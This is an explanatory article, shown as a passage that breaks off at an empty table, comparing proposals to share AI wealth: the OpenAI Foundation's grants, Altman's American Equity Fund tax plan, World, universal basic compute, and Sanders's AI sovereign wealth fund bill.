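In June 2026 OpenAI stated that the Foundation controlled the company, appointed all its directors and could replace them at any time. One aggregator website's claim that the Foundation lost control that April is therefore almost certainly wrong. Giving up control would also have required the Foundation's consent and advance notice to California. The October review does not mention a loss of control, which the critics who wrote it would have had strong reason to publicise.

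OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, and a month later Dina reported that it might list in 2027. After a listing, the Foundation would keep its power to appoint directors as long as it held the Class N stock, but it would face a much larger group of investors who had bought in for the profits. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that oversees share offerings, to look into Altman's business dealings before OpenAI lists.

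### $167 billion in shares and $41 million in grants

In December 2026 The New York Times obtained the Foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring. According to the newspaper's report, as quoted by Slashdot, the Foundation held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, which made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. The Foundation granted about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year.

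The Foundation's grants in 2025 came to almost three times the roughly $14 million it had at the start of the year. They were only 0.025% of its $167 billion in wealth, but that percentage is misleading because the Foundation received its shares two months before the end of the year. It also couldn't have spent the $167 billion without first finding buyers for shares in an unlisted company.

Giving in 2026 is a fairer test, since the Foundation has owned the shares all year. The Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, in *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, reported in December that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and had paid out several hundred million. The approved grants are about 24 times the total for 2025, but only 0.6% of what the Foundation owned at the start of the year.

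When the restructuring closed, Taylor also announced that the Foundation would initially focus on a $25 billion commitment in two areas. One is health, including open datasets for medical research and money for scientists. The other is "AI resilience", which means technical work to protect services such as power grids, hospitals and banks from the risks of AI, much as the cybersecurity industry protects them from hackers. Not For Private Gain noted a few weeks later that OpenAI hadn't said when it would spend the money. If all of the $1 billion approved so far counts towards the commitment, it makes up 4% of the total. At $1 billion every eight months, the Foundation would need almost 17 years to approve the full amount.

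The Foundation could afford to give money away faster. When OpenAI was worth $500 billion, the Foundation could have raised $25 billion by selling 5% of the company, which would have cut its stake from 26% to 21%. During Musk's trial, the press reported that OpenAI was worth more than $850 billion. At that value, the Foundation would need to sell only about 3% of the company to raise the same amount.

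### No law sets a yearly minimum

Under American law, a charity is either a public charity or a private foundation. A private foundation usually gets its money from one family or company. Each year it must spend roughly 5% of the value of its investments on its charitable work, and it pays a 30% tax on any shortfall. A public charity gets its support from a wider range of sources, or does work such as running a university or hospital. It has no minimum spending requirement, so its directors decide how much to spend and when. They must use its assets for its mission, and an attorney general can take them to court if they don't.

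Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation isn't a private foundation, as The New York Times noted. If it were, it would have to pay out about 5% of its assets each year. On $167 billion, that would be about $8.4 billion a year, enough to complete its $25 billion commitment in three years. The rule still would not have forced it to give more in 2025, because a private foundation has until the end of the following year to pay out each year's required amount.

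A private foundation and its insiders also can't normally hold more than 20% of a company's voting shares between them, and the OpenAI Foundation has 26%. Applying the private foundation rules to it would therefore bring the public more money sooner but could force it to reduce its voting stake in the company. The attorneys general could have avoided this tradeoff by making a minimum payout one of their conditions, since that would not have changed the Foundation's legal status.

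The Foundation also has nearly all its wealth in the company it is supposed to restrain. Its OpenAI shares were worth $140 billion at the end of 2025. If its safety committee stopped the release of a model and the share price fell by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion on paper, more than 300 times what it granted in 2025. Its warrant adds to the pressure because it pays nothing unless the share price rises steeply. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards speed when caution would serve the public better.

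Taylor presents the same link as a strength, since the Foundation will have more to give if the company does well. That is true, but the link also gives directors a respectable reason to put the company's growth first, because they can tell themselves that every delay deprives some future patient of a cure. If the Foundation sold shares steadily and invested the proceeds elsewhere, it would have less to lose from stopping a release and more cash for grants. It would also give up part of any future growth, and other shareholders could outvote it more easily.

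The same conflict could affect which grants the Foundation makes. Not For Private Gain gives two examples from the resilience programme. The Foundation might avoid funding research that could expose dangers in OpenAI's own models, and it might respond to unemployment by paying for courses that teach people to use ChatGPT.

### What the public was asked

OpenAI sought outside advice on its giving through a Nonprofit Commission, and in September 2025 it announced a $50 million People-First AI Fund for nonprofits. Taylor says the $25 billion commitment builds on both. The commission could make recommendations, but the Foundation's board, which the public does not elect, decides what to fund.

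In April 2025, nonprofits led by the San Francisco Foundation, which funds work on economic inclusion and workers' rights, petitioned California's attorney general to step in. They said that OpenAI "has failed to protect its charitable assets" and had soon abandoned its charitable mission, as quoted in TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. OpenAI replied that the petition contained "serious misconceptions". After the restructuring, other advocates called the Foundation's plans for its money self-serving.

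The People-First AI Fund partly answers that complaint. In the fund's second round, the OpenAI Foundation gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C., an average of about $307,000 each, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). The recipients include a legal aid office in Bakersfield, California, that is testing AI tools for taking on new clients, a jazz workshop in Nashville that wants to make its concert archive searchable, and a Hawaiian newsroom that uses AI to search the state legislature's records. The grants are unrestricted, and recipients can use any company's AI products or none.

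The fund still falls far short of a general sharing of OpenAI's gains. It supports groups that are exploring what AI can do for them, which suits a company that sells AI even if some of them choose a competitor's product. All the recipients are in the United States, although the Foundation's mission covers all of humanity. The two rounds totaled at most $100 million, or 0.4% of the $25 billion commitment. JustFix, a New York group in the second round, is exploring AI tools to help renters check their rent records and deal with eviction. Those renters may well benefit, but neither they nor JustFix would have any right to object if the Foundation chose not to fund JustFix again.

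## Altman's plan to tax companies and land and pay every adult

Unlike the OpenAI Foundation's grants, yearly payments from Sam Altman's proposed American Equity Fund would be a legal right for every adult American, because Congress would create the fund and finance it with taxes. Altman (2021) described the plan in *Moore's Law for Everything*, an essay he offered "in the spirit of a conversation starter". He thanks several people connected to the other proposals for reading drafts, including Cullen O'Keefe, the lead author of the Windfall Clause report, and two of Anthropic's founders, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark.

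### Why companies and land

Moore's law is the observation that computer chips become twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman expects AI to make housing, education, food and almost everything else cheaper in a similar way, because labour makes up much of the cost of most goods. If robots built a house on land the owner already had, using local materials and solar power, the house would cost little more than renting the robots, which would be cheap if other robots had made them.

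The same change would push the price of many kinds of work towards zero. Wealth would then come mainly from companies, especially those that use AI, and from land, since its supply is fixed. Altman argues that taxing incomes hasn't worked very well against inequality and will work much worse once people's jobs create less of the economy's value. He would tax the two assets instead:

- Companies above a certain size, which he doesn't specify, would hand over 2.5% of their market value each year in shares.
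- Owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value each year in dollars.
- Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly payment, partly in dollars and partly in shares, to use as they wished.

Altman would rather tax companies on their value than on their profits because companies can disguise profits, postpone them or move them abroad. At its first-day value of $1.75 trillion, Anthropic would owe about $44 billion in shares for the year, however little profit it made.

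The land tax comes from Henry George, a 19th-century American political economist. A plot becomes more valuable when other people open shops or build a railway near it, so George thought society should share in the gain. OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper was more conventional. Fortune reported that the paper proposed shifting taxation from wages towards capital gains and corporate income, although Altman had rejected corporate income as a target five years earlier.

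### Where the $13,500 comes from

Altman estimates that after ten years the fund would pay each of 250 million adults about $13,500 a year. His assumptions lead to that figure in five steps:

1. In 2021 American companies were worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion, or $80 trillion together.
2. Both double in value over ten years, to $160 trillion.
3. The new taxes make these assets less attractive and reduce their value by 15%, to $136 trillion.
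4. A 2.5% tax on $136 trillion raises $3.4 trillion a year.
5. Split among 250 million adults, this comes to $13,600 each.

Paying every adult the rounded figure of $13,500 would take $3.375 trillion a year, or 2.5% of $135 trillion. Less than half of the payment would be cash. Of the $13,600, the company tax would supply $8,500 in shares, and the land tax would supply $5,100 in cash, or $425 a month. The table shows how much the payment depends on the growth of asset values.

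| Change in asset values over ten years, before the 15% fall | Raised each year | Shares per adult | Cash per adult | Total per adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | $1.7 trillion | $4,250 | $2,550 | $6,800 |
| Up by half | $2.55 trillion | $6,375 | $3,825 | $10,200 |
| Doubled | $3.4 trillion | $8,500 | $5,100 | $13,600 |
| Tripled | $5.1 trillion | $12,750 | $7,650 | $20,400 |

Altman says company values have at least doubled per decade on average over the past century, but he concedes that land values have historically risen more slowly than he assumes. He also calculates as if every company paid the tax, although his plan would exempt those below the threshold.

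The 15% fall looks optimistic too. Suppose a company pays its shareholders 4% of its share price each year and they expect the business to keep growing as before. A yearly tax of 2.5% reduces their return by 2.5 percentage points. The share price would have to fall 38% to restore that return, because the same payout would then equal 6.5% of the price. If companies and land both lost that much value, the payment would be about $9,850. The real fall might be smaller, because investors would accept a lower return if the alternatives were no better.

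Altman would also phase in the tax, with the full rate taking effect only once the economy had grown by 50%. He notes that the last such increase before the pandemic took 13 years. At that pace, adults would not receive the full payment within the ten years he uses in his calculation. Growing by 50% in ten years would require growth of about 4.1% a year, and Altman expects AI to make the economy grow much faster than that.

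A single adult who owned a home on land worth $400,000 would owe $10,000 in cash and receive $5,100 in cash and $8,500 in shares. They would have to sell more than half of the shares to pay the rest of the tax. If the land were worth more than about $544,000, the tax would exceed the whole payment.

### How fast ownership would change hands

A company could pay the tax by creating new shares. A company with 975 million shares would create 25 million more, or 2.5% of the new total. An investor who owned 10% of the company would then own 9.75%. After ten years of this, the original owners would have 0.975¹⁰ of the company, or about 78%, and the other 22% would have gone to the public. After 28 years, more than half of the company would have gone to the public.

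The original owners could still become richer. If the company doubled in value over the ten years, their reduced stake would be worth 55% more than their original stake was at the start. Altman therefore insists that the rate stay well below companies' average rate of growth.

Despite its name, the fund would own very little, because the payment reaches $13,600 only if the fund passes on everything it collects each year. The 22% would therefore end up in millions of personal accounts. Altman would forbid people to sell or borrow against future payments but let them sell shares they had already received, which Growiec and colleagues would not allow. Under Altman's plan, anyone who sold all their shares would still get new ones the next year, which protects their income but doesn't give them lasting ownership.

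The plan also wouldn't give the public much control of AI companies. After ten years, an adult who had kept every share would own about a billionth of each company. Altman doesn't discuss how people would vote their shares, and the founders and large investors could easily outvote 250 million scattered shareholders.

### Gale's doubts and Altman's answers

In early 2022 the Centre for the Governance of AI invited Altman to discuss the plan with William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In the transcript, *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), Altman asks listeners to take his predictions about technology seriously but calls his economic and policy predictions "probably bad".

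Gale liked the idea of making everybody an owner and called company values and land "two good targets". He also agreed that the American income tax had come to fall more on labour and less on capital. His main doubt was whether the government could run a wealth tax. If it taxed only companies and land, rich people would move money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. If it taxed those too, officials would have to value each person's assets every year, including things that don't trade on any market. Governments tend to give up and exempt such assets, so the tax raises less.

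Altman replied that this was why he would tax companies rather than people. A company has a share price, so nobody needs to estimate its value, and the government can easily take a small part of its shares. He didn't much mind if rich people bought boats to avoid the tax, because a boat doesn't grow in value. He was willing to give up some fairness to get a tax the government could collect.

This answers Gale's point for listed companies. A private company has no daily share price, only the price that a few investors paid when it last raised money. Altman would let private companies with yearly revenue above $1 billion postpone the tax until they listed, for a limited number of years, and let them pay in cash if they stayed private for long. OpenAI would have come under this rule in 2026, since it had not yet listed. But a cash payment would bring back Gale's problem, because somebody would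 have to value the company.

Land is also hard to value, because a plot with a house on it rarely sells separately from the house. Altman suggests using federal assessors, or local assessors whose valuations the government would check against actual sales. If too many sale prices in an area differed widely from the official values, the assessors would have to revalue all the other properties there. If separating land from buildings were too difficult, he would tax both at a lower rate. Owners would then pay more tax when they built or improved a home, which they would not under a pure land tax.

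Gale suggested that a tax on consumption could often replace a wealth tax, since most people build up wealth to spend it. Combined with a basic income, it can take from the rich and give to the poor. If the tax is 20% of spending and everyone receives $10,000 a year, a person who spends $20,000 pays $4,000 and gains $6,000 overall, while a person who spends $1 million loses $190,000. Gale had found in his own research that this combination could put more of the burden on the rich than the income tax does. He acknowledged, though, that a consumption tax misses people who save to found a dynasty. It would also do little about the political power of AI billionaires, who spend only a small part of their fortunes.

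Gale was much more critical of Bill Gates's proposal to tax robots. If a robot is any machine that saves labour, he said, then washing machines and personal computers are robots. Governments mostly subsidise investment in such machines, so taxing them would counteract the subsidies.

Gale also questioned how evenly prices would fall. A haircut takes about as long as it did 300 years ago, and health care and education also depend on human contact. Altman's claim that $13,500 will buy far more in the future is therefore easier to believe for software than for nursing. It is also doubtful for housing, because land prices double before the tax in his own calculation.

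Ben Garfinkel, a member of the audience, asked why the government should hand out shares when it could tax capital and pay cash. Gale thought the choice would matter little in the short run, but that people are more likely to save shares than cash, so poorer families might build up wealth over ten or twenty years. Altman answered that if people get $3,000 in cash and Amazon's shares then rise by 25%, they resent Jeff Bezos for getting richer, whereas they are pleased if they were given a share of Amazon. He may be right, though owning shares would also give the public a reason to oppose regulation that lowered share prices. Altman acknowledges this risk and says strong government leadership would have to balance the wish for higher share prices against other aims, such as protecting the environment.

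### What the Constitution allows

The land tax might require a constitutional amendment. The US Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states in proportion to their population, and a tax on land is the standard example. This rule makes a flat 2.5% rate almost impossible. If a state had 5% of the country's people but only 2% of its land by value, its landowners would have to pay 5% of the total tax, so their rate would be 6.25%. The Sixteenth Amendment exempts income taxes from this rule but not land taxes.

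The company tax has a better chance. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* defends taxes paid in shares by citing a 1929 Supreme Court ruling that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The court considered the shells "ordinary articles of commerce", and company shares arguably are too. But the rule about direct taxes binds only Congress, not states like Maryland, so the federal government would have to present the company tax as an excise, a tax on an activity such as doing business as a corporation. Companies would probably reply that a yearly charge on their whole value is a tax on property. Sanders's 2026 bill could face the same dispute because it would also collect newly issued shares, as *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026) describes.

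Altman wants an amendment for a different reason. He worries that people would keep "voting themselves more money", so he would write the permitted range of the tax into the Constitution. An amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Elected governments would therefore make the decision, as the critics demand, but later governments could not set the tax outside that range without another amendment.

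He also suggests that most other taxes might eventually disappear, and he expects "government-funded industries" to come under pressure as people use their payments to choose their own services. If the government cut schools or health care as a result, a family could receive the full payment and still be worse off. The fund's effect on inequality depends on the rest of the budget, which Altman does not specify.

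### Companies that leave and people who get nothing

A company might try to escape the tax by moving its headquarters abroad. To prevent this, Altman's essay proposes "a simple test" based on how much of a company's revenue comes from America. A listener at the 2022 seminar asked how the test would work, and Altman answered that companies already have to report where their revenue comes from. He hoped that all countries would eventually adopt the same rate but called this "probably a pipe dream". Gale thought the problem could be solved, since the United States already taxes foreign companies on their American income.

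One version of the test would tax each company in proportion to its American sales. A company worth $1 trillion that made 40% of its sales in America would owe 2.5% of $400 billion, or $10 billion, wherever it had its headquarters. Growiec and colleagues mention a similar proposal, in which contributions to a public fund depend on domestic sales, but they expect any such scheme to work better if countries coordinate, because owners can otherwise move their capital. The land tax doesn't have this problem, because owners can't move land abroad.

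Altman was more worried that companies would pay money out to shareholders instead of investing it. If a company kept $1 billion to build a laboratory, its value should rise by about that much, and it would owe another $25 million in tax every year. It would owe nothing on the $1 billion if it paid it out as a dividend.

The plan also leaves out everyone who isn't an American citizen, even though American companies sell AI to the whole world. If a chatbot took the job of a call-centre worker in Manila, that worker would receive nothing. In HackerNoon's *Re: Sam Altman's American Equity*, a reply to an earlier version of the plan, an unnamed critic objects more broadly that much of the labour and raw material behind American wealth comes from other countries. The critic therefore wants a global trust in which every person has an equal claim.

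When asked about poorer countries at the seminar, Altman agreed that the world would eventually need a global solution. He guessed, with low confidence, that low-wage countries might gain the most from cheap AI. Gale expected that in the meantime resources would instead flow towards the United States and Europe if they led in the technology. It would be hard to persuade American voters to accept an equal global split. Divided among eight billion people, the fund's $3.4 trillion would come to $425 a year each.

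### OpenAI did not try it on itself

The HackerNoon critic also asks why Altman didn't start with his own company. When OpenAI began taking investors' money in 2019, it could have given every American a share of its profits, but it promised those profits to wealthy investors. The critic concludes that Altman wants other people to do the redistributing.

This is partly unfair, because OpenAI adopted a profit cap at the time. One company also can't do much alone. When OpenAI was worth $500 billion, 2.5% of its shares would have come to $12.5 billion, or $50 for each American adult. A company that diluted its investors every year while its rivals didn't would have found it harder to raise money, which is a good reason to impose the tax on all of them by law.

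But OpenAI did not need a law to give away shares. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake is about what the fund would have collected from the company in 12 years, but it doesn't entitle any citizen to a payment. In 2026 OpenAI proposed giving the public 5% of the company, equal to two years of the tax Altman had recommended. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* contrasts the offer with Sanders's demand for about half and accuses Altman of borrowing socialist language to make OpenAI's profits look generous.

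### From cash to a share of the economy

Altman has changed his mind several times about what people should receive. In 2016 he favoured cash, which is easy to understand and spend, but he had no source of money large enough to pay everyone a basic income.

In 2017, Altman's *American Equity* proposed giving every adult citizen a yearly share of US gross domestic product (GDP). The payment would start at a few hundred dollars and rise to between 10% and 20% of GDP once GDP per person had doubled. At the time, GDP per person was about $60,000 and roughly three-quarters of Americans were adults, so the eventual payment would have been around $16,000 to $32,000 per adult. The payment would grow with the economy, but Altman still hadn't said where most of the money would come from. The HackerNoon critic points out that GDP is an accounting total, not a pool of money that can be handed out. The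 2021 plan named two assets to tax to fund the payments.

### World pays people but has no income to share

A worldwide payment would need a way to check that nobody collects it twice. Altman co-founded World, known as Worldcoin until 2024, partly for this purpose. Its device, the Orb, photographs a person's irises and checks that they haven't signed up before. Those who pass get a digital identity and, in many countries, some of the project's cryptocurrency, WLD. The project had verified more than ten million people by 2025. By then, regulators in Kenya, Spain and elsewhere had ordered it to stop scanning, at least temporarily, because of privacy concerns.

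World's bigger weakness as a way to share AI's gains is that its currency, WLD, gives holders no claim on any AI company's profits. WLD is worth only what somebody will pay for it, and its price fell from a peak of $11.82 in March 2024 to about $0.25 in spring 2026, according to Coinlive. A person who received 25 WLD at the peak could have sold them for almost $300 then, but for only about $6 two years later. The project planned to create ten billion WLD, which at $0.25 each would be worth $2.5 billion, or about 31 cents for every person on Earth. Coinlive also reports that the World Foundation, the organisation behind the currency, sold about 239 million WLD for roughly $65 million.

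### A trillion tokens for everyone

In May 2024 Altman suggested that people might receive computing power instead of money, an idea he called "universal basic compute". Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* quotes him as saying that everyone would get a share of the capacity of a future model, GPT-7, which they could use, resell or give away. He said they would then own "part of the productivity", according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*.

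Altman extended the idea to the whole world in a July 2025 interview with the comedian Theo Von. The plan, which he called crazy, would divide part of the world's AI capacity equally among all people, who could use, sell or pool their shares (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*). People would receive this capacity as tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. Altman's figure was one trillion tokens each, according to Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything*.

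At $1 per million tokens, a trillion tokens would cost $1 million, and giving that many to each of eight billion people would cost more than 60 times what the world economy produces in a year. The plan becomes affordable only if AI gets far cheaper, which Altman expects. In his essay *Three Observations*, he estimates that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. At that rate, each person's trillion tokens would cost $1,000 after three years and $1 after six. By then the world could easily afford the plan, but people could not sell their tokens for enough to live on.

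People who kept their tokens could still use them for valuable work, but some would get much more out of them than others. In *The Participation Economy* (2026), a paper for ministers of the G20 group of large economies, OpenAI accepts that access alone won't spread the gains. In its own data, the heaviest tenth of corporate customers generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical ones in June 2026, up from 2.6 times in January. Anyone who couldn't use their allotment well would have to sell it, perhaps to one of those companies, for a cash income that rose and fell with the price of computing.

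The G20 paper is also much more modest than Altman's proposal. It recommends credits for computing power to help people start businesses, and access to AI through schools, libraries and job centres. This could be useful, but it would give people a service rather than an asset. It would also make governments large customers of companies like OpenAI.

### Altman's latest view of cash

Altman told Von that he used to be excited about basic income but now preferred "universal basic wealth", an ownership share that would grow over time. *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026) reports that he then said he didn't like the word "basic" either. He was firmer in April 2026, when he told Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, that his faith in a basic income had weakened (*Sam Altman on Where AI Models Go Next, with Nicholas Thompson*, The Most Interesting Thing in AI, 2026). He said a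 fixed payment "does not get at what we're really going to need", and he wanted collective ownership "in compute or in equities or something else".

Altman still doubts that the gains from AI will spread by themselves. In August 2026 he rejected Elon Musk's prediction that AI would make money irrelevant within ten years, and warned that AI was more likely to concentrate wealth, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Rejects Elon Musk's AI Utopia* (2026). The AI Corner's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman finally talked. 10 things matter* quotes him describing a possible future in which most people feel ten times richer but inequality grows and there are perhaps ten trillionaires.

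A legislature could keep a cash payment from falling behind a growing economy by tying it to GDP, as Altman proposed in 2017. Ownership of "something else" is also much vaguer than the 2021 plan, which set a tax rate, listed who would pay and estimated what each adult would receive.

In *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, Weeks objects that credits for computing power could make people dependent on companies for things they should have as citizens. She argues that real redistribution needs public legislation and progressive taxes. A company that issued the credits could change what they bought by raising its prices or retiring a model, and the people holding the credits couldn't vote the company out. Congress could also cut payments from the American Equity Fund, but it would have to change the law, and people who lost money could vote against the members responsible.

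## Public funds that hold shares in AI companies

A public wealth fund keeps its shares and pays citizens from the returns, so it could become a large and permanent owner of AI companies. Altman's American Equity Fund, by contrast, would pass on nearly everything it collected each year. O'Keefe and colleagues discussed a public fund, the Sovereign Automation Fund, in 2020. In 2026 OpenAI suggested that AI companies give a public wealth fund a small stake, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would make them hand over half of their stock.

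### Funds built on oil

The Alaska Permanent Fund has saved part of the state's oil revenue since 1976 and now holds $91 billion, according to Schena, who studies government investment funds. Its yearly dividend to residents reached $3,284 in 2022, fell to $1,000 by 2025 and is $1,200 for 2026. The swing is partly political, because legislators decide how to divide the fund's money between dividends and the state budget.

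Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, helps finance the ordinary government budget instead of sending cheques to citizens. The government spends about 3% of the fund's value each year. The fund buys shares only in foreign companies and generally may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any of them. It votes at shareholder meetings but doesn't try to run the companies.

Norway and Alaska used cash from oil to buy thousands of different shares and bonds, so a fall in the oil price doesn't wipe out their savings. A fund that received AI shares would start with all its money in one industry, where many companies consume cash instead of paying it out. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). The report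 compares the boom with the American canal mania of the 1830s and the dot-com bubble, when investors spent too much on a useful technology and prices later fell. Cameron's *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026) argues that AI companies differ too much from the industries behind Norway's and Alaska's funds for those funds to be a valid comparison.

One advantage of concentrating a fund in AI shares is that they could work as insurance. If AI takes over much of the work people do, AI companies may become far more valuable just as wages collapse, and the fund would pay the most when people most needed it. If AI disappoints, the fund would shrink, but most people would still have their jobs. The insurance would fail if competition made AI very cheap, because workers could then lose their jobs to AI while AI companies earned little profit.

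### Shares the US government already holds

In February 2025, President Trump called for a national wealth fund in an executive order, but Schena reports little progress since. The administration has instead taken stakes in individual companies, through 30 deals worth $27 billion in total, or about $79 per American.

The US government has used several legal routes to acquire stakes in companies. It took some under the Defense Production Act and others by converting government loans into shares, according to American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank. It acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel with money left over from a Biden-era subsidy programme, so Congress didn't have to approve new spending, according to speakers in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. It also obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which carries special powers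 over the company, as a condition of letting a Japanese firm buy the steelmaker. PYMNTS's *Congress Weighs Public Stake in AI's Potential Wealth Boom* lists this among the precedents for AI.

None of these deals created a citizens' dividend. Income from the shares goes back to the government, and Schena finds no rule that would direct income from AI shares to people who lose work or pay because of AI. Sharing that income with the public would therefore require a separate law or rule on how the government spends it.

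### OpenAI's 5%

OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth from AI. In the passage Gardels quotes, the fund could invest in AI companies and the many other firms using AI, and could send the returns directly to citizens. This breadth would make it more like Norway's fund than a collection of AI shares. The paper left policymakers and AI companies to work out together the hardest question, which is where the money would come from. OpenAI called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". By June it had received more than 400 responses and was choosing recipients for its research grants.

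In July the Financial Times reported that Altman wanted the leading American AI companies each to give 5% of their equity to a national fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake* describes the fund as modelled on Alaska's and puts OpenAI's value at $852 billion, based on its March funding round. At that valuation, a 5% stake would be worth about $42.6 billion.

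Nobody had agreed to this when the news broke. A person familiar with the talks called them very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would take part, Tom's Hardware reported. Altman had reason to include them, because giving alone would put OpenAI at a disadvantage with investors. Existing shareholders would give up fairly little, though. If OpenAI created new shares for the government, the OpenAI Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 24.7%, and everyone else's would shrink in the same proportion.

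If the shares were a gift, the government would not have to find money to buy them. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration would still probably need permission from Congress to hold them, or would have to place them in a body linked to the government. A law would also help the public because, without one, a later administration might sell the shares and spend the proceeds on something else.

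Trump was enthusiastic about the general idea, telling reporters in June, "It would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Vice President JD Vance said that Trump supported giving Americans a stake and preferred "pre-distribution" to handing out cash (Tom's Hardware, *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*). Huang and Manning use almost the same term. However, if the companies choose the size of the stake, it would do little to show that a government could make them share.

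Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put more weight on taxes in his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, many workers would probably need long-term income support. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) quotes him as saying that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a basic income. He also mentioned universal capital accounts, which would give each person their own investments. Anthropic had earlier listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among its policy ideas. Sanders's bill cites this as evidence of industry support, although neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had proposed giving up close to half of its shares.

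### What Sanders's bill would take

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in June 2026. It would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI businesses, which the bill divides into four kinds:

- data centres for AI
- chips, computers and other equipment for those data centres or for running AI at scale
- AI models that took at least 10²⁵ calculations to train, a threshold that officials would adjust each year
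- advanced robots for commercial or industrial use

Nvidia would therefore have to pay, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, so the fund would avoid the weakness of schemes that cover only AI developers.

Each company would issue new shares to the government until the government held half, which would halve every existing owner's percentage. The new shares would have to include every class of stock, so founders couldn't keep control by giving the fund only shares with few votes. At OpenAI this seems to include the Class N stock that lets the Foundation appoint directors, in which case the Foundation and the government would have equal power over the board. The Foundation's ordinary stake would drop from 26% to 13%. That would leave it less money for grants, though elected representatives would control what it lost.

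Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but each time a company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to issue the same number to the fund. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after paying the first tax, so the fund and the private shareholders each have $50 billion. New investors put in $10 billion, raising the company's value to $110 billion. The fund must still own half, or $55 billion, and the new investors want shares worth the $10 billion they paid. This leaves $45 billion for the earlier private shareholders, who have lost $5 billion to the fund.

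Private shareholders would thus lose half of whatever the company raised, a serious cost in an industry that needs so much capital. Some companies would probably borrow instead, and heavy debts would make them more likely to fail if the boom ended.

The $200 million threshold could also discourage growth. A start-up with AI sales of $199 million would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe a 50% stake. If the start-up was worth $4 billion, its owners would lose $2 billion by crossing the threshold. Sanders could have avoided this jump, as the Windfall Function does, by making the stake rise gradually with sales.

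Large technology companies would have 90 days to separate their AI businesses from their other businesses. An AI company could no longer own shares in other kinds of business, have directors in common with them or form joint ventures with them. Separation keeps the tax from applying to a company's other businesses, such as grocery shops. But Google has built AI into its search engine and would find it hard to separate the two, especially in 90 days. The same rules might also force Microsoft to give up its stake in OpenAI.

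Opponents told The Center Square that AI companies would leave the country. The bill tries to prevent this by treating a company that moves abroad as American if its old shareholders still own most of it, or if its managers remain in the United States and it still does significant business there. These rules might keep existing companies from leaving, but they would do less to stop founders from starting their next company abroad.

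### Who would vote the government's half

Under Sanders's bill, seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares. The president would appoint them, with the Senate's approval, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. Besides the chair and vice-chair, the commission would include people who represented labour, public safety or national security, and people with experience of large investment funds, AI and privacy. Commissioners would have to sell any AI shares they owned, and for five years after leaving they couldn't work for an AI company covered by the bill.

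No party could hold more than four of the seven seats, but four is a majority, and when one party controls both houses of Congress, its leaders would write all the lists. Commissioners would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump has challenged such limits in court, so a president might have more influence over the commission than Sanders intends.

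With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority. It could not win a vote if every other shareholder opposed it, but it would usually get its way because small shareholders often don't vote. It would also elect as many directors as its shares allowed. Those directors could put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition or the environment ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. The commission would publish its votes every quarter.

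Sanders told reporters that the public needed "the ability to stand up and say no", and presented this as the main difference from Altman's approach. The bill could make it difficult to say no to every leading developer at once, because it protects competition by forbidding the commission from using its votes to coordinate competing companies. If the commission wanted them all to delay their next models, the companies could argue that this was coordination. If it delayed only one, that company's customers could go to a rival, a problem that ordinary regulation can avoid by applying one rule to all companies.

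### What each American would get

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that half of the companies' stock would be worth $7 trillion at June's valuations, which puts their combined value at $14 trillion. The table divides this stake and several smaller ones among 340 million people. It uses OpenAI's March value and Anthropic's first-day value of $1.75 trillion.

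| Public stake | Value of the stake | Per American | Yearly payment at 4% | Yearly payment at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
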